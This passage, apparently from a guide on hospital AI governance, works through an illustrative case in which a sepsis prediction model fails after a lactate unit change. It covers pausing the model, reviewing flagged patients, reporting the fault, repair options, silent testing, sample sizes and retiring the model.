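Suppose each additional unit of lactate adds 0.2 to z, the sum from which the model calculates risk. A normal lactate of 1.5 mmol/L is now reported as 13.5 mg/dL, so z rises by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and the odds of sepsis are multiplied by e^2.4, or 11. A patient who scored 2 now scores 18, far above the alert threshold of 6. Physicians don't notice the error because their screens show "13.5 mg/dL, normal". The automatic check for impossible values does not catch it either, since a very sick patient can have a lactate of 13.5 mmol/L.

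A new analyzer can also cause the opposite error. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, an article on reusing laboratory data, warns that an update may change a result's name, and the old database column then gets no new values. A model that reads the old column would score patients without a current lactate and could miss those whose lactate is high.

### From the first call to a working fallback

**ILLUSTRATIVE: Timeline for pausing the sepsis model**

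| Time | What happens | Who acts | Time limit | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 21:40 | Report: after three alerts in an hour for patients who look well, a nurse calls the switchboard to request a halt | Bedside nurse | As soon as the nurse suspects a fault | Charge nurse |
| 21:42 | Triage: the operator asks which model it is and whether a patient needs help now | Switchboard operator | 2 minutes | Nursing supervisor |
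| 21:43 | Page: the on-call informatics physician does not answer | Switchboard operator | 15 minutes for an answer | On-call medical administrator, who answers at 22:02 |
| 22:02 | Questions to the nurse, the laboratory and the record-system analyst | Medical administrator | 10 minutes | No one; the administrator decides without whoever does not answer |
| 22:15 | Decision: pause the model on every ward, in silent mode | Medical administrator | 15 minutes after answering the page | Chief medical officer |
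| 22:40 | Software change: alerts and scores disappear | On-call record-system analyst | 30 minutes after the order | IT duty manager, after 10 minutes without an answer |
| 22:55 | Notice: the last of the 20 wards gets its telephone call | Nursing supervisor and a colleague | 15 minutes after the alerts disappear | Medical administrator |
| 23:00 | Check: no screen, telephone or pager still gets an alert | Analyst, with a nurse on one ward | 20 minutes after the change | IT duty manager |
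| 23:00 | Fallback: the higher-risk wards start a manual screen | Ward nurses | Start within 30 minutes of the pause and finish within 2 hours | Charge nurse, who asks the supervisor for staff |
| 23:00 | Review of patients flagged since the new analyzer started | On-call ward physicians | 1 hour for patients nobody has seen, 4 hours for the rest | Rapid response team |
| Sat 07:00 | Handover to the day shift | Charge nurses and on-call staff | Before they leave | Nursing supervisor |
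| Sat 08:00 | Call to the clinical and technical owners | Medical administrator | By 08:00 | The owners' deputies |

Every limit in the table is a design choice. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that hospitals have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable AI alerts "rapidly", but neither they nor the Duke white paper gave specific times. The closest published figure is ONC's recommendation to activate backup systems within two hours of an unplanned outage. In this case, the fallback starts 80 minutes after the nurse's call but five hours after the fault began.

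Most of the delay came before anyone called. A nurse who has learned to expect false alerts may put up with many more of them before she suspects a fault. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* quotes a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital on its sepsis flag: "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". Someone with that opinion is more likely to dismiss a sudden increase in alerts than to report it.

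The administrator knows little about the model but needs only three answers to decide. The nurse describes what she saw. The analyst counts 34 patients with alerts since 18:00, when about seven would be usual, and finds that 29 of the 34 have a new lactate result. The laboratory confirms that it is using a new analyzer. The written stop triggers include a new laboratory test introduced without an assessment, so the administrator can order the pause before anyone works out the error in the units.

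Before changing anything, the analyst should save a copy of the current settings. In Wright and colleagues' survey of medical information officers, 41% reported malfunctions that began when someone accidentally turned a rule on or off, according to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*. After the change, the analyst should therefore confirm that an unrelated alert, such as one for drug allergies, still works.

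The analyst can use the stored scores to check that the sepsis alerts have stopped. When a patient's hidden score crosses 6, the analyst asks the ward nurse whether anything appeared on her screen or telephone. This is a better test than waiting a few minutes to see whether an alert appears. By 22:40 the model has flagged 38 patients in 280 minutes, or about one every seven minutes. At that rate, ten minutes would pass without an alert about a quarter of the time even if the analyst had changed the wrong setting.

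In this case nothing appears on the ward, but the rapid response team's pager goes off. A separate rule, written by a colleague two years ago, pages the team whenever a score passes 12. Silent mode makes this failure likely because other rules can still read the scores. If the analyst had checked only the bedside screens, the team would have spent the night visiting patients whose nurses had no alert and could not explain the visit. The analyst turns the rule off at 22:58 and adds it to the map of dependencies.

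Telephoning 20 wards at 90 seconds each takes one person half an hour, so the supervisor needs a second caller. Each caller should write down who answered and ask that person to repeat the screening times. A nurse who was on a break or who moves from another ward at 03:00 can still miss the news, and may then assume that the lack of alerts means her patients are well. The notice that replaces each patient's score is there to inform her, and the charge nurse should also mention the pause to anyone who joins the ward during the night.

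The hospital's fallback has nurses screen patients at 08:00 and 20:00. If the model is paused at 22:40, the 20:00 screening time has passed and the next is more than nine hours away. The higher-risk wards therefore do an additional screen at once, which takes six staff-hours for their 120 patients at three minutes each. Patients on the other wards go unscreened until morning, because screening them too would take another 14 staff-hours on a night shift.

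### Patients scored since the change

Hiding the alerts doesn't help the 38 patients the model has already flagged. Laboratories have a routine for this kind of problem. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises staff to confirm that the fault is real, then establish which tests it affects and how long it has lasted, and list the samples it could have affected. The same routine applies to a predictive model, except that the hospital should pause the model before confirming the fault, because a flood of alerts, unlike a wrongly rejected batch of samples, can't wait.

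The review should start from the first affected result, which may be earlier than the official start. In this case the laboratory's log shows that the new analyzer reported its first patient result at 17:48.

The most urgent flagged patients to find are those who have sepsis but whose nurse dismissed the alert along with the false ones. If the software sends only one alert per patient per day, a patient with a false alert at 19:00 may have become ill at 21:00 without setting off another. Physicians should therefore begin with the patients nobody has examined since their alert, then see those who started antibiotics because of an alert and may not need them. At five minutes per patient, one physician can see 38 patients in about three hours, and two physicians can do it in half that time.

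A fault that lowered the scores would need a much wider review, because the patients at risk would be those without alerts. The physicians could not examine all 400 inpatients before morning, but the technical owner could recalculate the scores with corrected data and give the physicians a list of patients who should have had an alert.

### Whom to tell, and what to ask of them

Joyce and colleagues recommend pathways for reporting significant AI safety events to the governance body and, when warranted, to senior leaders. Each call should have a purpose, or staff will come to treat it as a formality. The clinical owner must judge by morning whether the fallback is good enough for the weekend. The chair of the governance committee should hear about the halt on Monday, mainly so that the chair can arrange the restart group's time and check whether other models use lactate. The committee can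 read the record at its next meeting.

The executive on call should hear within an hour if a patient may have suffered serious harm, if the wards can't staff the fallback, or if the on-call staff have failed to answer. Only an executive can bring in agency nurses or cancel Monday's elective surgery to free staff. Serious harm may also trigger the legal reporting deadlines described earlier.

The hospital's first outside call should go to any other hospital that sends samples to the same laboratory, because that hospital's model may be failing too. The next should go to the vendor, which may know whether its software can convert units and can warn other customers. The vendor did not cause this fault, and its update notices would not have warned of it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, similarly separates changes in the local laboratory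 from vendors' updates because the two may need different monitoring.

A hospital shouldn't depend on the vendor to pass on the warning. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors center at MedStar Health, said at a Duke event that record-system contracts typically leave the liability with the hospital (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). NIST recommends sharing errors and near misses directly with organizations that run similar systems, and the vendors' user groups that Joyce and colleagues describe would be one place to do it.

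Other reporting channels reach more hospitals but are too slow to warn them the same night. ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, has expanded its free, confidential reporting network to cover suspected AI errors, HIT Consultant reported in August 2026. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a wider risk. The National Law Review says the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance suggests similar reports, without patients' identities, through patient safety organizations, which collect safety reports from many hospitals. It also mentions a registry run by CHAI.

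### When the two owners disagree

On Saturday morning the clinical owner wants the alerts back by noon, because two wards are short of nurses and have already skipped screens. The technical owner wants the model off until someone has tested a unit conversion. Under the sample delegation, neither owner can veto a pause or end one alone, so the model stays off. This settles the disagreement for the day, but the rule will always favor the owner who prefers to wait.

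To find out what the two owners disagree about, the hospital can ask each for the two estimates that the pause rule needs: the chance that the model is faulty and how well the fallback is working. Here both are almost certain that the model is faulty but disagree about the fallback, so another day of data analysis would change nothing. In the earlier comparison, a severely drifted model did worse than no screening at all, so if this fault is as bad, even a weak fallback is no reason to turn the alerts back on. The clinical owner is right that two wards need help, and the remedy is more nurses.

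If the owners still disagree after an hour, they should take the matter to the chief medical officer, who can move staff, strengthen the fallback or bring the restart group's meeting forward. The record should include both opinions in the owners' own words. If the disagreement comes before a pause, the on-call decision-maker listens to both owners and decides within the usual time limit.

### The halt record

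The decision-maker should fill in the first part of the record that night, which takes about five minutes. Others can add to it later, with their names and the time, but nobody should edit the original entries. A decision that was uncertain at 22:15 will look obvious by Monday, so a reviewer needs a record of what the administrator could see at the time.

**ILLUSTRATIVE: Completed halt record**

| Field | Entry |
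|---|---|
| Model version | Sepsis model 2.3, alert threshold 6 |
| Trigger | New laboratory test in use without an assessment (stop level) |
| Data seen | 34 patients with alerts from 18:00 to 22:10, against about 7 usually; 29 had a lactate result from the new analyzer |
| Not known at the time | Cause of the jump; whether any flagged patient has sepsis |
| Options considered | Warning: would not reduce the workload. Higher threshold: false scores are too high. Excluding patients with a new lactate: software cannot do it. Old analyzer: unavailable until Saturday noon. Silent mode |
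| Decision and reason | Pause in silent mode. The written trigger requires it, and nurses cannot pick out the true alerts |
| Person and time | Dr. M. Okoye, on-call medical administrator, Friday 22:15. The informatics physician did not answer a page at 21:43 |
| Units affected | All 20 adult wards |
| Software change | J. Brandt hid alerts and scores at 22:40 and turned off the rapid response pager rule at 22:58 |
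| Fallback started | Manual screen on higher-risk wards at 23:00, then at 08:00 and 20:00; other wards at 08:00 |
| Patients reviewed | All 38 flagged since 17:48, by 01:40. Two had sepsis, one of them untreated until the review. Physicians stopped antibiotics for three others |
| Added Saturday 09:30 | Technical owner confirms that the model read mg/dL as mmol/L |
| Review date | Saturday 22:15, restart group |

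The hospital should keep the same record when someone considers a halt and decides against it. Suppose that one Tuesday in January 14.6% of patients have an alert, which is above the review level. The on-call physician finds that influenza admissions have risen, the inputs look normal and nurses are answering alerts on time. The entry should give those facts, the decision to leave the model on, what would change that decision, the physician's name and a time for the next review, such as 09:00 on Thursday.

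Physicians may resist writing this down, because the entry will look bad if the model turns out to be failing. But a physician who checked the inputs and gave a reason is in a better position than one with no record, and the hospital needs the entries to set its triggers. In the earlier example, five real faults in 20 reviews gave a starting estimate of 25% for the chance that an alarm is real. If that hospital had paused the model six times, five of them for real faults, and had recorded only the pauses, it would have estimated the chance at 83% and paused far too readily.

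### Logs, charts and protected review

Besides preserving evidence, NIST recommends keeping a database of system changes that includes the reason for each change and how staff tested it. After a pause, the technical owner should stop any automatic deletion and make a read-only copy of four things:

- the scores from a week before the change onward, with the inputs exactly as the software received them
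- the alerts, including who received each one and when they opened it
- the settings before and after the pause, including units and dependent rules
- the laboratory's log of which analyzer and method produced each result.

The exact inputs matter because someone will correct the chart. Once the laboratory converts Friday's results to mmol/L, the record shows a lactate of 1.5 beside a score of 18, and nobody can tell why the model gave that score. Details such as the analyzer's configuration are easy to forget. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* notes that they may exist only in the laboratory's own system, so a copy of the hospital record would not contain them. A hospital could reasonably keep all of these records for as long as it keeps the patients' charts, since someone may file a claim years later.

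A patient's chart should contain what happened to that patient. An entry might read, "Sepsis alert at 20:10 used a lactate result in the wrong unit. Examined at 23:25, no sign of infection, antibiotics stopped." Staff should mark the false score as unreliable but leave it in place, because it is the reason the patient got antibiotics. The chart should not include the argument between the owners or speculation about who forgot to tell whom about the analyzer.

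That discussion belongs in the hospital's safety review. If a hospital prepares an analysis for a patient safety organization and reports it there, the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act generally keeps that analysis confidential and out of most lawsuits. The Act does not protect the chart or other original records, even if the hospital sends the organization a copy. State laws add protections that vary.

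The hospital should keep the halt record out of the protected system, because nurses on later shifts, the vendor and perhaps a regulator all need to read it. The record should be an ordinary document limited to facts and reasons, and the investigation of causes and mistakes should be kept separate. The hospital's lawyers should decide before any incident where each document will be filed.

### Duke Health's flag for AI events

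The nurse should also file a safety report. It won't get the alerts switched off that night, but reviewers can later search such reports for patterns. Duke Health's AI flag should make the relevant reports easier to find. At the event where Ratwani spoke, Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI governance program, said the health system was introducing the flag, Healthcare Innovation reported in March 2026. Neither that article nor the white paper she co-wrote gives results from the flag.

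A clinical reviewer and a governance monitor work with the model's owners to examine each flagged event and its cause. According to Economou, the reviewers reach their own conclusion, which is a useful safeguard when an owner has reasons to defend the model. The reviewer records the severity, cause, remedy and potential for harm, even if no one was hurt. Complaints that don't concern safety go to a separate inbox. Dashboards then count issues by model, severity and location, so a cluster on one ward should stand out.

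The flag works only if staff suspect the model. Ratwani called MedStar's comparable mechanism "a weak solution" because people may blame something else, and on that Friday a nurse could easily blame the laboratory or a busy shift. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year, which suggests that such outputs are hard to recognize. The sample was small and may not be representative. Joyce and colleagues report that some health systems have a specialist review every safety report that might involve a clinical AI tool. For a sepsis model, the technical owner could go further and check every report of late sepsis treatment against the stored scores, whether or not anyone ticked the box.

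Someone should also tell the nurse what came of her call. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends such feedback so that clinicians know the hospital has noted their concern and, where appropriate, acted on it.

### Pauses with no end date

By Monday the laboratory has fixed the units and everyone involved has other work. If the record has no review date, the alerts may stay off. Although the hospital paused them on purpose, their absence can go unnoticed as easily as that of the reminders Wright and colleagues studied. Nurses may also gradually stop doing the manual screens that replaced the model, so patients would not be screened either way.

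The software that hides the alerts should require a review date for each pause and page the chief medical officer if that date passes without a decision. Extending a pause should require a new entry with a reason and a new review date. The nursing supervisor can also read out the list of open pauses at the daily staffing meeting, where a ward that has stopped screening is likely to come up anyway.

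## Restarting or retiring the model

On the review date, the restart group decides whether to turn the alerts back on. The medical administrator could pause the sepsis model on Friday night because it might be failing, but the group has to be fairly sure that it works before restarting it.

A failed restart can do lasting damage to users' trust in a model. According to *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024), once users have noticed that a model is inaccurate, a hospital has to make a systematic effort to explain the correction and regain their trust. If the alerts return on Monday and fail again on Wednesday, nurses may keep ignoring them long after someone has fixed the second fault.

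### What the restart group should see

Before it decides, the group should have:

- a cause that explains which patients the fault affected and which it did not
- proof that the repaired inputs reach the model correctly
- results from a silent test on current patients
- separate results for the groups of patients the hospital chose in advance
- a short notice that tells staff what has changed.

The unit error passes the first test. Of the 34 patients with alerts that evening, 29 had a lactate result from the new analyzer, and the remaining five are close to the usual number of alerts for an evening. If 15 patients had lacked a result from the new analyzer, the group should have suspected a second fault.

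Sometimes the scores return to normal and nobody finds out why. The fault could then come back, so the group should restart the model, if at all, only with a lower stop level and an early review. Good results elsewhere don't make up for not knowing the cause. Yousef and colleagues apply the same principle in their scorecard for pathology AI, where a high score in one area cannot offset an unmet critical requirement in another.

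The notice matters most when the repair changes what a score means, because a nurse who has learned to worry about a score of 8 needs to know if 8 is now ordinary.

### Where a pause fits in model maintenance

Davis and colleagues divide model maintenance into four approaches. Preventive maintenance means designing models that are less sensitive to change. In preemptive maintenance, people watch for planned changes, such as a software update, and adjust the model beforehand. In responsive maintenance, automated monitoring triggers an update when performance drops. In reactive maintenance, a user complains, and the model's managers then investigate, update or disable the model.

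Davis and colleagues want hospitals to keep the reactive approach as a last resort, although it was the one that worked that Friday. A preemptive check of the new analyzer would have prevented the fault. The restart group should therefore identify which earlier check could have caught the fault and add it before the alerts return. The framework comes from a perspective article with no new data, so there is no evidence yet that hospitals using all four approaches need fewer pauses.

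Updating a model before restarting it may not bring its performance back to an acceptable level. Hospitals also cannot correct for some changes until they have collected enough data from the new conditions. For example, a hospital that has just opened a cancer ward has to treat enough cancer patients before it can retrain the model on their data.

### Choosing a repair

The table compares the main repairs. The times are rough judgments for a mid-sized hospital.

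| Repair | Suits | Data needed | Time | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | A wrong unit or a moved field | Stored inputs from before and after the fault | Hours to days | Someone converts the same values twice |
| Change the threshold | Scores that have shifted but still rank patients well | Recent scores, and outcomes to check for missed cases | Days to weeks | The shift continues and the new threshold soon stops working |
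| Recalibrate | Risks that are too high or too low overall | Dozens of recent cases, or more for a complex correction | Weeks | The old threshold selects different patients |
| Retrain | Changed links between inputs and outcome | Hundreds of recent cases or more | Months | The model learns from patients whose care the old alerts had changed |
| Replace | A fault nobody can repair, or a clearly better model | A full local validation | Months | New blind spots and an unfamiliar scale |

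The simplest form of recalibration adds a constant to z, the sum from which the model calculates risk. Suppose again that the scores predict 40 sepsis cases and the hospital finds 60. Adding ln(60/40), or about 0.41, multiplies every patient's odds by 1.5, so a risk of 4% becomes 5.9%, and the order of the patients stays the same. If the hospital keeps the alert threshold at 6, nurses will get alerts for the same patients as they would with the old scores and a threshold of about 4. Recalibrating also makes a score of 6 mean a 6% risk again, which lowering the threshold doesn't do.

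If high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low, the analyst also has to multiply z by a number below 1. If the meaning of individual inputs has changed, neither correction is enough and the model needs new weights. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer testing, recommends choosing among these steps based on how the model has deteriorated and how much data is available.

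When there are few recent cases, adjusting the model's constant may be better than refitting the whole model. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that this smaller repair was more reliable when the error was mostly uniform and current outcomes were scarce. They used survey data, so the finding needs checking in hospitals, but the reason for it, that refitting takes many cases, applies generally. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases for each weight in a model. A model with 30 weights would need 300 cases, which would take 100 days to collect at three cases a day.

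The case for regular retraining is stronger when outcomes arrive quickly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated a model that predicts whether a child will be admitted, which a hospital knows within hours. The calibration intercept (ideally zero) was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 with none. An intercept of 0.321 would normally mean that the true odds of admission were 38% higher than predicted. Adding a constant to the predicted log-odds could correct much of that error without retraining.

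Retraining a model already in use can also degrade it further, according to a study of 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (OR Manager, 2023). If alerts lead to treatment that prevents deaths, a retrained model may rate patients with the same warning signs as low risk. A pause partly reduces this problem, because the model's alerts are hidden and cannot influence care. The fallback can still influence care, so the analyst should record which patients it flagged.

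Replacing the model is the best-documented repair. When the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues moved to the second version of Epic's sepsis model, they kept the alert workflow the same and left the original version scoring patients silently, which allowed a direct comparison. The second version was more accurate at every site, but unlike the first, it could not reliably score some patients early on. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded its first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, which meant excluding between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. Those patients would have had no reliable score before their sepsis began.

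Cleveland Clinic compared a new sepsis tool with its older ones at one hospital in 2024 and early 2025. *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a tenfold drop in false alerts and 46% more identified cases. These figures come from the clinic's own news release, so another hospital would need to run its own test before expecting the same improvement.

### When the manufacturer has to make the change

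If the model is a medical device, the hospital can still hide its output or repair a laboratory feed, and can usually adjust the alert threshold within the range the instructions allow. The manufacturer normally makes any changes to the model itself, and a hospital that retrains a device it bought may take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

In the United States, the manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved the change in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the three parts of such a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

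The plan includes acceptance criteria. If a retrained model fails them, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even if a hospital wants its alerts back. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

A manufacturer also can't add a plan during a pause without going back to the FDA, so before buying a model, a hospital should ask whether it has a plan and whether the plan covers recalibration to local patients. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that FDA-authorized devices with a plan come with information about each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The restart group should ask for this information, but it still needs results from the hospital's own patients.

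### Testing the repair in silent mode

Running the repaired model on old records is a useful first test, but it can miss faults in the live connection. The researcher Weissman said in STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) that data sources are "totally different" in real time. The repaired model therefore also needs a silent test on live data.

The test should count alerts as nurses would receive them. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a time after the first one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the area under the curve for the second version of Epic's model fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when researchers accounted for muting. They suspect that early false alerts had silenced later, better-timed ones. A hospital that ignores muting in its silent test could therefore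 approve a model that works poorly on the ward.

Yousef and colleagues point out that even a good silent test can't show how alerts will affect workload or decisions. There is no standard pass mark for silent tests, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found that testing methods still vary.

A hospital should choose its own criteria for restarting a model, because published criteria may not suit the condition it predicts. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, proposes accepting a model only if its calibration slope is between 0.90 and 1.10, its average calibration error is below 0.03, and its net benefit exceeds that of the current strategy. The second criterion is too lenient for sepsis. If 6% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives everyone a 4% risk has an average calibration error of 0.02 and meets this criterion, although it underestimates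 the risk by a third. The third criterion is the most useful, because the current strategy during a pause is the fallback care.

### How many patients the test needs

To estimate sensitivity s to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of sepsis cases needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d².

Estimating a sensitivity near 60% to within 10 percentage points requires about 93 sepsis cases (n = 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01). If 6% of admitted patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 1,550 admissions, which takes 31 days at 50 a day. Confirming the outcomes could add another two weeks.

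The fallback therefore has to last about 45 days. In the earlier example, screening the higher-risk wards twice a day and the others once took 26 staff-hours a day, which comes to 1,170 hours over 45 days. Overtime may cover the extra work for a weekend but not for six weeks. The hospital should find out whether the wards can sustain the fallback before it needs to halt the model.

A margin of 10 points is still wide. In the earlier net benefit example, the sound model caught 60% of cases, the mildly drifted one 55%, and the severely drifted one 40%. The test should usually distinguish the sound model from the severely drifted one, but not from the mildly drifted one. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 369 cases, or four months.

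False alerts reveal drift sooner and more clearly because there are more of them. Over 1,550 admissions, the sound model in that example would produce about 280 false alerts and the mildly drifted one about 350, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The group should look at both results.

The group may also be able to identify a bad repair early. If the model has caught only 9 of the first 30 cases after ten days, its true sensitivity is probably between 17% and 48%, and the group can reject the repair. It shouldn't use such early results to approve a repair, because checking every few days gives a poor model several chances to pass by luck.

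A restart needs the month-long test only when the model has new weights, the patients are different, or the meaning of familiar data may have changed. The lactate fault changed only the units, so the earlier validation still applies. The technical owner can convert the stored results, confirm that the scores match what the model would have given before, and watch live scores for a day or two.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Toronto children's hospital tests its models in silent trials, whose length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A readmission model needs at least 30 days after the last discharge. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier event that is correlated with the outcome. For a model that predicts death, that event might be transfer to intensive care,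 although a model can predict one better than the other.

Subgroups take longer to assess because they have fewer cases. If cancer patients account for 20 of the 93 cases, the margin of error for them is about 21 points, and reducing it to 10 would take nearly five months. In the meantime, the group can restart the model for everyone else and keep cancer patients on the fallback.

### Options for small hospitals

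A hospital with 10 admissions a day, 3% of them with sepsis, would need 310 days to see 93 cases. Accepting a margin of 15 points would reduce the requirement to 41 cases, which would still take more than four months.

Ten such hospitals could collect 93 cases in a month by pooling their data, if they all used the same model version, repair and definition of sepsis. Even then, the model could perform well on the pooled data but badly at one hospital, so each hospital should at least check its own alert rate and review the cases the model missed.

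Chart review gets more information from the same number of cases. A clinician can check whether an alert would have come before treatment and whether the patient had sepsis. The reviewer should also read a random sample of charts without alerts, because reviewing only flagged patients can't reveal missed cases. The hospital can also run the repaired model on two years of past admissions, which would contain about 220 cases. This works well for a repaired data feed, but not for a very recent change in the patient population.

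Restarting the model in stages limits the damage if the evidence is misleading. The hospital can restore alerts on one ward, keep the fallback running there for a week, then add other wards. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's health, similarly recommends a pilot after the silent phase to test how alerts reach staff and how failures are handled. One ward will provide little evidence about accuracy, because even the larger hospital, with three sepsis cases a day across 20 wards, sees only about one case a week on each.

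### The decision at the review date

| Decision | When it fits | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The group knows the cause and the repaired model beats the fallback | Keep a way to reverse the repair, and review after 30 days |
| Restart with limits | The model works overall, but one group of patients fails or has too few cases | Name the excluded patients, their fallback and the next review date |
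| Extend the pause | The fallback is holding and specific evidence is on its way | State what is missing, who will provide it and when |
| Retire | Nobody can repair the model, or it is no better than the fallback | Start the retirement checklist |

An extension is the easiest choice because it upsets nobody on the day. Requiring the group to name the missing evidence makes it harder to postpone the decision out of habit. If the evidence is still missing at the second review, the group should explain why a third review would help.

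The policy also has to cover what happens to a paused model if nobody reviews it. Missed reviews may be common, since *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, says that most deployed clinical AI tools never get a systematic re-evaluation. Without a review, the model could restart by default, be retired by default, or stay paused.

An automatic restart makes sense only if the fault was certain to end by itself, such as a scheduled laboratory outage, and even then someone should check the inputs. It would prevent a useful model from staying off just because three busy people failed to meet. But if nobody has investigated the fault, it is as likely to be present as it was on the night of the pause. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of severe drift was enough to keep the model off when the fallback worked as planned.

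Automatic retirement puts the burden of acting on the people who want the model back, usually the clinical owner and the vendor, who have the knowledge and the motive to do so. With an automatic restart, ward nurses would have to organize against alerts they may not know are returning. But with automatic retirement, a hospital could lose a model that saves lives because of one missed meeting, and leave rules that depend on it in place because nobody planned the removal.

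A reasonable compromise is to leave the model off after a missed review and have the chief medical officer convene the group, as in the sample delegation. After 90 days, the AI governance committee reviews the pause and retires the model unless someone presents evidence for a restart or a dated plan to gather that evidence. Ninety days is twice the time the larger hospital needs for its silent test. A small hospital would need longer, and a model with trial evidence that it reduces deaths might too.

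### Retiring a model

Yan and colleagues expect some models to have a limited life, because their performance declines beyond repair, a better model appears, or clinical practice changes. Detailed public accounts of hospitals retiring a predictive model for such reasons are hard to find. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also found little direct evidence of how organizations adapt and retire models in routine practice.

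Most of the retirements that hospitals have described involve other kinds of tools. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, Baptist Health South Florida said it had dropped a program for directing patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available. City of Hope stopped using a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns, and FMOL Health ended a contract for billing software before launch. None of the retirements in the article involved a risk model that had drifted. John Muir Health kept some disappointing pilots because the vendors were still improving them. That can be sensible for a pilot, but it is a weak reason to keep sending doubtful alerts.

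Planning for retirement should cover what happens to the data, what the organization learned and whom it will tell, according to the *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*. For a sepsis model, the work should go in this order:

1. Choose the permanent replacement. Manual screening that wards tolerated for six weeks may not last, so an automatic rule-based score is often better.
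2. Remove or rewrite every rule, list and report that uses the score, using the map of dependencies.
3. Turn off the calculation, including silent mode, and check that nothing still displays or acts on an old value.
4. Save the scores, inputs, settings, model version and halt records, and get any logs the vendor holds before the contract ends.
5. Tell staff that the model is gone for good, remove the "score off" notices, and update the inventory of AI tools.

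If the technical owner turns off the calculation before removing the rules, one of them may treat the missing score as a low one.

Before step 3, the hospital should use the silent scores to check whether the alerts would have helped during the pause. Asking nurses is worthwhile, but clinicians in the pediatric emergency trial valued alerts that had made no measurable difference. A better test is to count the patients whom the silent model flagged before staff acted. Suppose it flagged 56 of 93 sepsis patients during the pause, but clinicians had already ordered antibiotics or cultures for 44 of them when the model flagged them. The alerts would have given an earlier warning for 12 patients, along with about 280 false alerts, or 23 for each early warning. A hospital that considers nine false alerts as bad as one missed case would have little reason to bring the model back. Someone should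 also read the charts of those 12 patients to see whether any were harmed while waiting for treatment.
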